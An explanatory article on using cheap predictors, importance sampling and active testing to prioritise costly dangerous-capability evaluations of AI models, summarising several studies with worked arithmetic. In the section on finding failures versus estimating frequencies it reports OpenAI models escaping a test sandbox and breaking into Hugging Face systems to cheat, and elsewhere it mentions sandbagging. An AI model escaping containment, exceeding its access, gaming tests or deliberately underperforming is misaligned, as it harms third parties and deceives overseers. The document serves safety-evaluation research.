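# Using Cheap Predictors to Decide Which Costly AI Evaluations to Run

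## What is being predicted, and when a test can be skipped

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, either by helping someone or by acting alone. The harm might be a break-in at a power company's network, or an untrained person making a virus with the model's guidance. AI companies run these tests on their new models, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and nonprofits such as METR. Some developers have made "if-then commitments", which are promises to pause training or tighten security once a model reaches a stated level of ability. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a call for research proposals from the funder Coefficient Giving, points out that these promises rely on accurate tests.

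Thorough tests are slow and expensive, and new models arrive too quickly for evaluators to run every test on each one. Evaluators therefore look for predictors, which are cheap models, formulas or quick tests used to estimate the result of a costly evaluation before anyone runs it. For example, a set of written biology questions, which a model can answer in minutes, might serve as a predictor for a laboratory trial that takes a summer. When a predictor is reliable, evaluators can spend the money they save on other tests. The risk of relying on a poor predictor is a miss, which is a dangerous ability or failure in the target model (the model under test) that the predictor does not flag.

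### What an evaluation involves

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), frames the question as how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. The answer can differ greatly between a novice and a state laboratory, even for the same model.

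*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes four steps in evaluating a model in practice, based on the safety plans of the large developers. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk.

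People usually take a model's failure at the proxy task as a sign that the model is safe. This follows only if nobody could do the real task without being able to do the proxy, and only if the evaluators got the model to show its full ability. Drawing out that ability through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing is called elicitation, and it can change a result completely. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. With a new set of tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

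Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. They allow that, in principle, evaluators who are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities could rule out some dangers from misuse by people. The costly evaluation is still an imperfect measure, and a predictor that learns to reproduce its results will also miss what the evaluation misses.

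### What thorough tests cost

Expert grading is one reason evaluations are expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals judged AI work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each model needed nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all, and each comparison took over an hour on average. That is about 2,000 hours of expert time per model, roughly a working year for one person. GDPval does not test for danger, but any test that asks for open-ended expert work has a similar grading expense. OpenAI, which built the test, also trained an automated grader. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but OpenAI does not treat it as a full substitute for them.

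Trials with human participants cost more and take longer. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. METR (2026) puts the cost at $1.9 million. The participants worked over eight weeks, and the project took four people more than a year. METR regards skilled staff as a tighter constraint than money. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

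Long agent runs, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, need no participants but use a lot of computing. *PaperBench* asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and one evaluation costs about $9,500 according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face. The article also reports that running nine models once through nine agent benchmarks costs about $40,000. Running each test eight times to measure the agents' reliability would raise that to about $320,000.

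These evaluations tend to cost more as models become more capable. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, estimated that the computing cost of a task roughly doubles when the task would take a person twice as long. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some frontier evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Capping the tokens is risky because, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the cap changes the measured ability.

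Evaluators already skip tests because they lack time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 agent runs that should in theory take a day but usually takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check whether the agent cheated. METR says it may skip some releases. Its May 2026 update had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

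### Three decisions a predictor can inform

The smallest decision is which questions to ask within one evaluation, which answers to grade, and how often to repeat a run. A mistake here usually makes the score less precise, but it can also delay or prevent the discovery that a model has passed a danger threshold. Bova simulated an evaluator who ran short of money and dropped the hardest tasks first. With a score based on the weighted share of tasks solved, the evaluator noticed late, or never, that a model had passed the threshold, which Bova set at tasks of roughly two weeks. Fitting a curve to success against task length let the evaluator detect the crossing on time, even with a small budget. This second result is partly built into the simulation, because Bova designed the models to follow the same kind of curve.

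A larger decision is whether to run a whole evaluation on a given model. An evaluator who skips the laboratory trial has no score for it, so the predictor is the only evidence of what the result would have been. The other results may not show that anything is missing.

A predictor can also help human red-teamers decide where to look. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully, and either people or programs can do it. Skilled people can try only a small fraction of the possible approaches. A wrong prediction wastes some of their time, but they can notice something odd and follow it outside the suggested area, so errors are easier to correct than when the test is skipped.

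### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Whatever the decision, the evaluator needs to know what the test is for. A test may aim to find a failure, so that the developer can fix it or hold the model back, or to estimate how often failures occur. A predictor that works very well for finding failures can make the estimate of their frequency badly wrong.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 test scenarios, and a predictor marks 1,000 of them as suspicious. The model fails in 5% of the suspicious scenarios and 0.1% of the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.59%. If the developer can afford only 1,000 runs, testing random scenarios will find about six failures, while testing the suspicious ones will find about 50. But treating the 5% failure rate in the suspicious scenarios as the overall rate would overstate how often the model fails more than eightfold.

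Importance sampling does both by testing suspicious cases more often than they occur and then reweighting the results. If the tester splits the runs evenly between the two groups, about 25 failures turn up, and weighting each group's failure rate by its share of all scenarios (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1%) recovers the overall rate of 0.59%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average if the whole test is repeated many times, but any single estimate may be off. Five hundred runs in the unsuspicious group will often produce no failures, which gives an estimate of 0.50%, and one failure there raises it to 0.68%. A tester who never runs the unsuspicious scenarios cannot learn their failure rate.

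Stopping a test early is also dangerous when successes are rare. AISI's optstop tool ends the runs in one part of a test once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. But AISI warns that some tests are meant to detect a single rare success, and the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a 78% chance of failing 50 times in a row.

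The two aims correspond loosely to two things that evaluators measure, capability and propensity. A capability is what a model can do, and one verified success shows that the model has it. A propensity is what a model tends to do, including how often and in what circumstances. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes propensity work as the study of whether AI systems "may take catastrophic actions in practice", as opposed to whether they could. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Their ability to exploit an unknown software flaw was a capability, but their use of it to cheat on a test reflected a propensity, which a score for hacking skill would not have predicted.

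Elicitation suits capability measurements much better than propensity measurements. Testers should push the model as hard as possible when measuring a capability. For a propensity, they have to keep conditions close to ordinary use, or the pushing itself produces the behaviour. A propensity can also distort a capability measurement, since a model inclined to hide its skills might deliberately do badly on the test. Barnett and Thiergart discuss this possibility under the name "sandbagging".

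### The decision rule

Whether to run a costly evaluation is a bet like any other. Let *p* be the chance that the test would give a dangerous result, *L* the loss from missing it, and *C* the cost of the test. The evaluator should run the test if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If a test costs $200,000 and missing a dangerous result costs $10 million, the test is worth running whenever the chance of a dangerous result, *p*, is above 2%. A predictor helps apply this rule by separating candidates with a higher *p* from those with a lower one.

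Take an invented case with 100 pairs of model and risk area, such as one model and cyberattacks. Five of the pairs are dangerous, and a full evaluation of any pair costs $200,000, so testing them all would cost $20 million. A cheap screen catches 90% of the dangerous pairs and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. On average it sorts them like this:

| | Dangerous | Safe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 19 | 23.5 |
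| Not flagged | 0.5 | 76 | 76.5 |
| All pairs | 5 | 95 | 100 |

If the evaluator runs the full test only on flagged pairs, the bill falls to $4.7 million. That saves $15.3 million and misses half a dangerous pair on average. Skipping the unflagged pairs therefore pays only if a miss costs less than $30.6 million. The rule gives the same answer for a single pair: each unflagged pair still carries a 0.65% chance of danger, and 0.65% of $30.6 million is the $200,000 that the test costs. (The example treats the screen as free, which favours skipping. It also treats the full evaluation as infallible, which favours testing, since skipping a test that would itself overlook some dangers loses less.)

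A loss of $30.6 million would be large for a nuisance, but *L* includes everything that a timely warning would have prevented. Investigating an incident can itself be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 in tokens. A deadly epidemic would cost many billions of dollars. If a miss costs $1 billion, an evaluator can skip a $200,000 test only when the chance of danger is below 0.02%. To bring the chance that low in the example, the screen would have to catch 99.7% of dangerous pairs. Showing with 95% confidence that a screen is that good would require testing it on about a thousand known dangerous cases without a miss, and nobody has such a collection of dangerous models.

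A much weaker predictor can still be useful when there is no money to test everything, because choosing what to test first requires far less accuracy than choosing what never to test. An evaluator who can afford only 23 or 24 of the 100 evaluations will catch an average of about 1.2 of the five dangerous pairs by choosing at random and 4.5 by using the screen. The savings from skipping a test also depend on what is already under way. METR notes that most of the cost of a human trial is fixed, so adding a model to a trial that already has participants is straightforward, and leaving it out saves little.

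### When the target model is new

This arithmetic depends on the 90% catch rate being correct. An evaluator can measure that rate only on models whose dangers are already known, and then has to extrapolate to a model that is stronger or built differently. Precursor evaluations, which are easier tests of a component skill that should appear before the dangerous one, also depend on extrapolation. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can yet show that the component skill must come first, or that there will be enough time to act between the two.

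Suppose the screen catches only half of the dangerous pairs among the new models. It now flags an average of 21.5 pairs instead of 23.5, a drop too small to notice, but it misses 2.5 dangerous pairs instead of 0.5. Skipping the full test on unflagged pairs then saves money only if each missed pair causes a loss of less than about $6.3 million, down from $30.6 million. The evaluator could discover the change by running the full test on some unflagged pairs. Testing ten chosen at random would cost $2 million, with slightly more than a one-in-four chance that at least one is dangerous.

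## Simulated drivers and walkers: a failure predictor trained on weaker agents

A reliable AI system produces few failures for a predictor to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained the predictor on failures from earlier in the same system's training, when it still failed often. They tested the method on two simulated agents, one that drove a racing car and one that kept a humanoid body on its feet. Because the trials were simulated, the researchers could also run millions of random ones to check the predictor's results, which nobody could do with laboratory trials or a human red team.

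### Why random testing takes so long

To test an agent at random, an evaluator draws situations as often as they occur in normal use, runs the agent in each one and counts the failures. If the agent fails at a rate of ε, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−*n*ε). After 1/ε trials that chance is still 37%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below ε, the evaluator needs about 3/ε trials without a failure. (An appendix to the DeepMind paper puts the chance of seeing no failures in 2/ε trials above 50%, but it is about 14%.)

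Uesato and colleagues imagine a car maker for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the car is worth selling only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence requires about 300 million miles without a crash. Driving that far would take one car almost 700 years at 50 miles an hour, day and night.

Short random tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. The study's median humanoid agent, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, fell once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator would need to run about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent took to train.

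### Learning from weaker versions

The failure predictor is a function *f*(*x*) that estimates the probability that the agent will fail given the starting situation *x*, such as the shape of a race track or the humanoid's first pose. Calculating *f* takes almost no computation compared with running the agent.

Running the finished humanoid agent for 300,000 episodes would yield about three falls, far too few to train a failure predictor. Uesato and colleagues instead used episodes recorded while the agents were still being trained, when they "fail more often but in related ways". They discarded the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid ones. The predictor's inputs were the starting situation, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's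 actions. The last two let it separate the difficulty of a situation from the weakness of the agent at the time.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions have trouble with the same situations. In the simplest case, the probability of failure splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, agent) = *g*(*x*) × *h*(agent),

where *g* is the difficulty of the situation and *h* is the agent's general tendency to fail. Suppose an early version fails once in 100 episodes and the finished one once in 100,000. The early version then provides 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn *g*. The finished agent's *h* remains hard to learn, but an error in it does no harm. Multiplying every score by the same constant changes neither the ranking of the situations nor how often the evaluator tests one relative to another.

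Real failures do not fall into such clear groups, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished agent fails in entirely new ways. Suppose the car learns late in training to accelerate hard on long straights, and then hits the wall where they end in a gentle bend. The earlier, slower versions never crashed there, so the predictor would rate those tracks as safe.

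### Searching for a failure

The search draws a fresh batch of random situations, 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, runs the agent only on the one with the highest *f*, and repeats this until the agent fails. If *f* were exact, it would be faster to run the single most dangerous situation over and over. But a learned *f* might give its highest score to the wrong situation, and the evaluator could then repeat that situation forever without a failure.

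The researchers tested five agents of each kind. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid failed if it fell and its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median across the five agents with the range in brackets.

| | Guided by *f* | Replaying training failures | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | No failures found | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
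| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |

The median saving was 198-fold for driving and about 3,100-fold for the humanoid. In elapsed time, the guided search found a humanoid failure in six minutes on average, against 77 hours for random testing. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes. With training time included, the guided search was 61 times faster than random testing for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving.

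The simplest alternative is to rerun every situation in which the agent failed during training, starting with the most recent. This was usually about ten times faster than random testing for the humanoid. But one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every situation on its list while still failing elsewhere, so the evaluator had to go back to random testing. For driving, fewer than 20 of the recorded situations could occur in the test, and none produced a crash. A developer who checks each new model against a list of known failures could have the same problem. The learned predictor did better because it could score situations that the agent had never met.

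Relying on *f* more heavily, by making batches ten times larger, also helped. The median number of episodes needed fell to 3 for driving and 11 for the humanoid. With batches ten times smaller, it rose to 23 and 173. If the highest scores had mostly been errors, larger batches would have made the search worse.

### Estimating the failure rate

To estimate how often the agent fails in normal use, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be how often a situation occurs, *q*(*x*) how often the evaluator tests it, and *f*\*(*x*) the true probability that the agent fails in it. Each failure counts with a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so a failure in a situation tested at ten times its natural rate counts for a tenth. The average estimate is then

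Σ *q* × *f*\* × (*p*/*q*) = Σ *p* × *f*\*,

which is the true failure rate *R*. This holds for any choice of *q*, provided that the evaluator sometimes tests every situation in which the agent can fail.

The choice of *q* does affect how far a single estimate may be off. The variance contributed by one trial is

Σ *q* × *f*\* × (*p*/*q*)² − *R*² = Σ *p*² × *f*\*/*q* − *R*².

Since *R* is fixed, the best *q* is the one that makes the last sum as small as possible. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with the fact that the testing probabilities *q* add up to 1, gives

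(Σ *p* × √*f*\*)² ≤ (Σ *p*² × *f*\*/*q*) × (Σ *q*) = Σ *p*² × *f*\*/*q*.

The left side does not depend on *q*, so it is a lower bound for every testing plan. The two sides are equal exactly when *q* is proportional to *p* × √*f*\*. The evaluator should therefore test each situation in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability.

Because of the square root, testing rates vary less between situations than failure probabilities do. If two situations are equally common, but the agent always fails in the first and fails 1% of the time in the second, the best plan tests the second a tenth as often as the first. Testing it only a hundredth as often would give each of its rare failures a very large weight and make the estimate unstable.

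The evaluator draws a situation *x* at random and runs the agent on it with probability √*f*(*x*), otherwise discarding it. Each failure adds 1/√*f*(*x*) to a running total. The evaluator divides the total by the number of runs and multiplies the result by the average of √*f* over a large random sample of situations. This average takes little compute because it requires no runs of the agent. Uesato and colleagues suggest replacing the exponent of one half with a smaller one if *f* is likely to be too low. An exponent of zero would make the method equivalent to random testing.

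To measure accuracy, the researchers first established the true failure rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. They then counted how many episodes each method needed to estimate those rates within a factor of three in 95% of attempts. For driving, the guided method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. These reductions, about 15-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those in the search for a single failure of any kind, because an estimate has to include every common kind of failure.

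Uesato and colleagues take these results as evidence that the guided method sampled every kind of failure, because badly undersampling one kind would have made the estimates erratic. A factor of three is a loose standard for this, since an estimate that misses half of the failures still meets it, but they found that the guided method also did better at tighter and looser tolerances.

The estimates were good enough to help choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never failed under random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the safest.

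### A failure region that the predictor overlooks

Suppose an agent always fails in two regions, A and B, and never fails anywhere else. Each region makes up one in 10,000 cases, so the true failure rate is 0.02%. Earlier versions of the agent failed in A but not in B, so *f* is 0.25 in A and 0.0001 everywhere else, including B.

The square roots are 0.5 for A and 0.01 for B, and the average of √*f* over all cases is about 0.01005. The evaluator therefore tests A at about 50 times its natural rate and B at 99.5% of its natural rate. In 1,000 guided trials, A comes up about five times, and each failure adds 0.002 percentage points to the estimate, for a total of 0.01%, which is correct for A. B has only a 9.5% chance of being tested even once.

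About nine runs in ten therefore never sample B, and their estimates average half the true rate. In most of the others, B comes up once and adds 0.1 percentage points, which raises the estimate to more than five times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased, because its average over many runs is the true rate of 0.02%, but few single runs come close to that rate.

In a typical run, the evaluator would see no sign that the estimate is wrong. With five failures in A, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.001% to 0.019%, which excludes the true rate. Random testing would still be worse, since 82% of random runs of this length contain no failures. But either method needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of sampling B, so the guided method doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to find a failure that the predictor does not recognise.

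The predictor can also make a worse error by scoring a dangerous region lower than ordinary cases. Suppose *f* in B is one in 100 million. The evaluator would then test B at only 1% of its natural rate. If B did come up once in 1,000 trials, the resulting failure would raise the estimate to about 10%, or 500 times the true rate.

A minimum sampling rate limits this damage. The evaluator draws a fixed share of the trials at random and the rest with the help of *f*, and calculates the weights from the combined sampling rates. If the random share is 10%, every case keeps at least a tenth of its natural rate, and no failure can have a weight above 10. Statisticians call this defensive sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies it to control systems, with the random share as a setting for how far to trust the surrogate model. In the example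 with the worse error, it has these effects:

| Share of trials drawn at random | Failures found in A per 1,000 trials | Trials for a 95% chance of sampling B | Weight of a failure in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 3,000,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 275,000 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 59,000 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 30,000 | 1.0 |

A 10% share reduces the failures found in A by a tenth and makes B about eleven times quicker to find. But it cannot raise B above its natural rate, so it would not have helped in the original example.

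Uesato and colleagues propose a related safeguard: running guided and random tests side by side, and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This takes at most twice as many trials as random testing alone. With few trials, the evaluator can still miss failures. In the example, 500 random trials would contain 0.1 failures on average, so the evaluator would fall back on the guided estimate. Their humanoid predictor also gave higher scores to poses unlike any in its training data. That helps with dangerous situations that look unusual, but not with ones that closely resemble many safe situations.

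Other methods for rare events have the same weakness. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that standard methods can underestimate failure rates without any sign of trouble, and offers a method with a guarantee against this. The guarantee requires, roughly, that if one case causes a failure, every more extreme case does too. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) applies a later version of the method to driving algorithms, where quantities such as speed can be ordered. Language model prompts have no obvious order from less to more extreme.

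### Finding weaker versions of a language model

Researchers applying the idea to language models have tried several substitutes for the weaker agent, including other agents' results on the same tasks. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) gave each coding task a difficulty β and each agent an ability θ, and calculated the probability of success by applying a logistic function to θ − β. When failures are rare, the probability of failure in this model is close to e^β × e^(−θ). Uesato and colleagues used the same split into situation and agent as their simplest case.

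Ge and colleagues measured their predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect). On unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it scored 0.841, against 0.718 for assuming each agent's average success rate. But it cannot make predictions for a new language model, because there are no past results for calculating the model's ability. Even with an ability score, the formula ranks the tasks in the same order for every agent, so it could not represent a new model that fails on tasks that older ones solve.

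High scores of this kind mostly reflect the difficulty of the tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that a predictor given only how often each task had failed could score 0.945, although it could not tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. Such a predictor is enough for choosing which tasks to test, but not for deciding when to abandon a long run. In the DeepMind study, *f* likewise depended only on the starting situation. When runs of the same task were compared, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55, while stopping early became worthwhile at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) adds that an alarm based on difficulty flags the failures that a second attempt rarely fixes.

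Smaller models are another possible substitute, if they fail in the same ways as larger ones. *CritICL* (2026) ranks types of reasoning error by how common they are and finds that the rankings for small and large models match closely within a family (correlations of 0.91 for Qwen models and 0.88 for Llama models), but much less closely across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection of benchmarks, and that more accurate models agree more often. Both results support the assumption that small and large models fail in the same ways, but only for common errors. A failure that happens once in 100,000 cases barely affects these statistics, so two models could match closely on them and still differ in their most dangerous failures.

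Sometimes the target model fails often enough for its own failures to serve as training data. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that errors clustered. In one problem, about 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their method learned to test such cases more often, while still including some random cases, and needed up to 156 times fewer model runs. This worked because the models still failed on roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of the questions and each question took little compute. The researchers left out problems on which a model failed too rarely to measure. Uesato and colleagues had rejected training on the target's own failures for the humanoid because it would have taken far more than 300,000 episodes.

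Developers can also forecast rare harmful outputs by sampling from a less safe copy of the target model and reweighting the results. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models' internal activations to make harmful answers more common, and matched the results of random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also mixed the original model back in to set a minimum sampling rate. But they did this separately for each token, and an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. With an equal mixture, each token's weight can be at most 2, but the weight of a 100-token answer can in principle reach 2¹⁰⁰.

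In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found real counterparts of region B. They trained a model to write more secure code, then partly reversed that training to make insecure code common again. In one task, the less safe version produced none of the insecure programs that the target model had written in direct tests. The reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the directly measured rate, with a 95% interval of only 0.8% to 2%. In another task, a single rare failure raised the estimate to 11 times the measured rate. Extrapolating the trend in failure rates from the less safe version to the target gave estimates of 1.3 and 0.86 times the measured rates in these two cases. For a version of the second target model saved one training step later, extrapolation gave only 0.12 times the measured rate on the same task.

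These experiments used short outputs from fairly small models. For agents that work over many steps, evaluators would also need to know how often each situation arises. The DeepMind researchers set those frequencies in the simulator, but the developer of a new agent has to guess them before release, and they may change as people find new uses for the agent. Attackers don't choose situations at random, so for deliberate misuse, searching for the worst case is more informative than estimating the average failure rate.

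## Active testing: choosing which answers to grade

With a benchmark, the evaluator has the complete list of questions and wants the model's average score on it, so nobody has to guess how often each situation will arise. Grading is often the expensive part. A model can answer 10,000 medical questions in an afternoon, but a doctor who spends five minutes on each answer would need more than 800 hours to check them all. In active testing, the evaluator selects a few hundred answers for the doctor to check and uses them to estimate the score on all 10,000.

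*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) developed the method on image classifiers, and several groups have since adapted it to language models. Like the DeepMind study of simulated agents, the method uses importance sampling, but it draws from a fixed pool and never grades the same item twice.

### Selecting an item

The evaluator starts with a pool of *N* items and enough money for *M* labels. A label is information that only an expert can supply, such as the correct diagnosis for an X-ray or a grade for an essay. The evaluator uses it to calculate the target model's loss on that item, which is higher for worse answers. In a pass/fail test, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. For a model that outputs probabilities, researchers often use the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This makes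 the loss very large for a confident mistake. The aim is to estimate the risk, *R*, which is the average loss over the whole pool.

An evaluator who knew every loss in advance could find *R* from a single draw. Suppose each item is selected with probability *q* = ℓ/*S*, where ℓ is the item's loss and *S* is the total loss of the pool. Dividing the selected item's loss by *N* × *q* then gives *S*/*N*, which is *R*, no matter which item is drawn.

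In practice, a surrogate model provides a guess at the losses. For each item *x*, it gives a probability π(*y*|*x*) to every possible label *y*. The acquisition function, which is the rule that scores items for selection, is the loss to expect if those probabilities are right:

*a*(*x*) = Σ π(*y*|*x*) × loss(*f*(*x*), *y*),

where *f*(*x*) is the target model's answer and the sum runs over the possible labels. An item's chance of selection is its score divided by the total score of all the items still ungraded.

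Suppose the target model gives a 95% probability that a film review is positive. If the surrogate also gives 95%, the expected logarithmic loss is 0.20. If the surrogate gives 50%, the expected loss is 1.52, and the review is nearly eight times as likely to reach the expert. The expert therefore sees many items on which the two models disagree. When both models confidently make the same mistake, the expected loss is low, so the expert will probably never see the item.

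In a pass/fail test, *a*(*x*) is the surrogate's estimate of the failure probability. The DeepMind researchers had derived the square root of that probability as the best rule. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the square root of the expected squared loss, which is the same quantity when every loss is 0 or 1.

### The LURE weights

The selected items are harder than average, so their plain average makes the model look worse than it is. Kossen and colleagues corrected this with the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which some of them had devised earlier for choosing training data. It multiplies each loss by a weight:

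estimate = (1/*M*) × Σ *v*ₘ × ℓₘ,

*v*ₘ = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*ₘ) − 1].

Here ℓₘ is the loss on the *m*-th item that the expert grades, and *q*ₘ is the probability with which the program selected it at that step. *N* − *m* + 1 items remain at step *m*, so random selection would give each a probability of 1/(*N* − *m* + 1), making the square bracket zero and the weight 1. If the expert grades 100 items from a pool of 1,000, the first item has a weight of 0.28 if it was selected at five times the random rate, and 9.1 if it was selected at a tenth of that rate.

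The fraction (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) is there because the expert grades each item only once. By step *m*, the evaluator knows *m* − 1 of the losses exactly and has to estimate only the remainder. A single draw gives an unbiased estimate of the risk:

*A*ₘ = (1/*N*) × (ℓₘ/*q*ₘ + the sum of the losses already known).

LURE is a weighted average of these *M* estimates, in which step *m* counts in proportion to 1/((*N* − *m*) × (*N* − *m* + 1)). Later steps count more because they use more known losses. Grouping the terms by loss gives the formula for *v*ₘ. As the budget approaches the size of the pool, the weights *v*ₘ approach 1 and the estimate approaches the true average.

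As in other importance sampling, a bad surrogate doesn't bias the estimate, but it can give single items very large weights. Giving every item a minimum chance of selection, such as a tenth of its chance under uniform random sampling, again keeps the weights below about 10.

For classifiers trained on 50,000 images, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on one with 100 categories. The surrogate that needs the least compute is the target model itself, with selection based on its own uncertainty. For a standard network trained on only 250 images, this did worse than random sampling. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, a much simpler model. It made different mistakes from the network, so it could help find the network's confident errors even though it was no better at classification.

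### Letting the surrogate supply the missing answers

LURE uses the surrogate only to decide what to grade. The active surrogate estimator (ASE), which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, also uses it to fill in the labels that nobody bought. The estimate is the average of the expected loss over the entire pool:

estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *a*(*x*).

The expert's labels are used only to train the surrogate. Since no weights are involved, the evaluator can pick whichever items would improve the surrogate most. Kossen and colleagues designed a selection rule that compares several versions of the surrogate that fit the known labels. It favours items on which their predictions differ, especially where the target model's loss could be large.

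On image classifiers, ASE had lower errors than LURE. In one experiment it did so without using any of the 50 available labels, because the surrogate had already learned enough from the training data. But ASE has no protection against a bad surrogate. In another experiment, the test included the digit seven, which was missing from the target model's training data. Nearly all of ASE's error there came from imperfect training of the surrogate, and about 0.03% came from the size of the pool and the type of surrogate. Both ASE and LURE did poorly unless the researchers retrained the surrogate on the new labels.

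A new AI model could create a similar mismatch. Suppose older models never failed on a certain kind of prompt, and the surrogate predicts that the new model will pass every prompt of that kind. ASE would count them all as passes, and grading answers to other prompts would do little to change that. LURE would sometimes select one of these prompts, and if the model failed it, LURE would give that failure a large weight.

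Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found a way to use cheap predictions for the whole pool without that bias. Let ℓ̃ be the predicted loss on an item and *R̃* the average predicted loss. They apply the LURE weights to

ℓ − λ × (ℓ̃ − *R̃*)

instead of to ℓ. The subtracted part averages zero over the pool, so the average is still *R* for any fixed λ. If the predictions follow the true losses, the differences vary less than the losses do. With the best λ and the same selection rule, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, and one of 0.3 removes 9%. A badly chosen λ makes the estimate worse.

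This method usually beat random sampling, LURE and ASE on four tabular and two image datasets. Random sampling also beat LURE on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the true losses poorly. The researchers did not test language models.

### Using one language model to test another

Retraining a surrogate after every few labels is impractical when the surrogate is a large language model. Instead of retraining, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, put up to 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt. They then left the surrogate unchanged, so it had to process each item in the pool only once.

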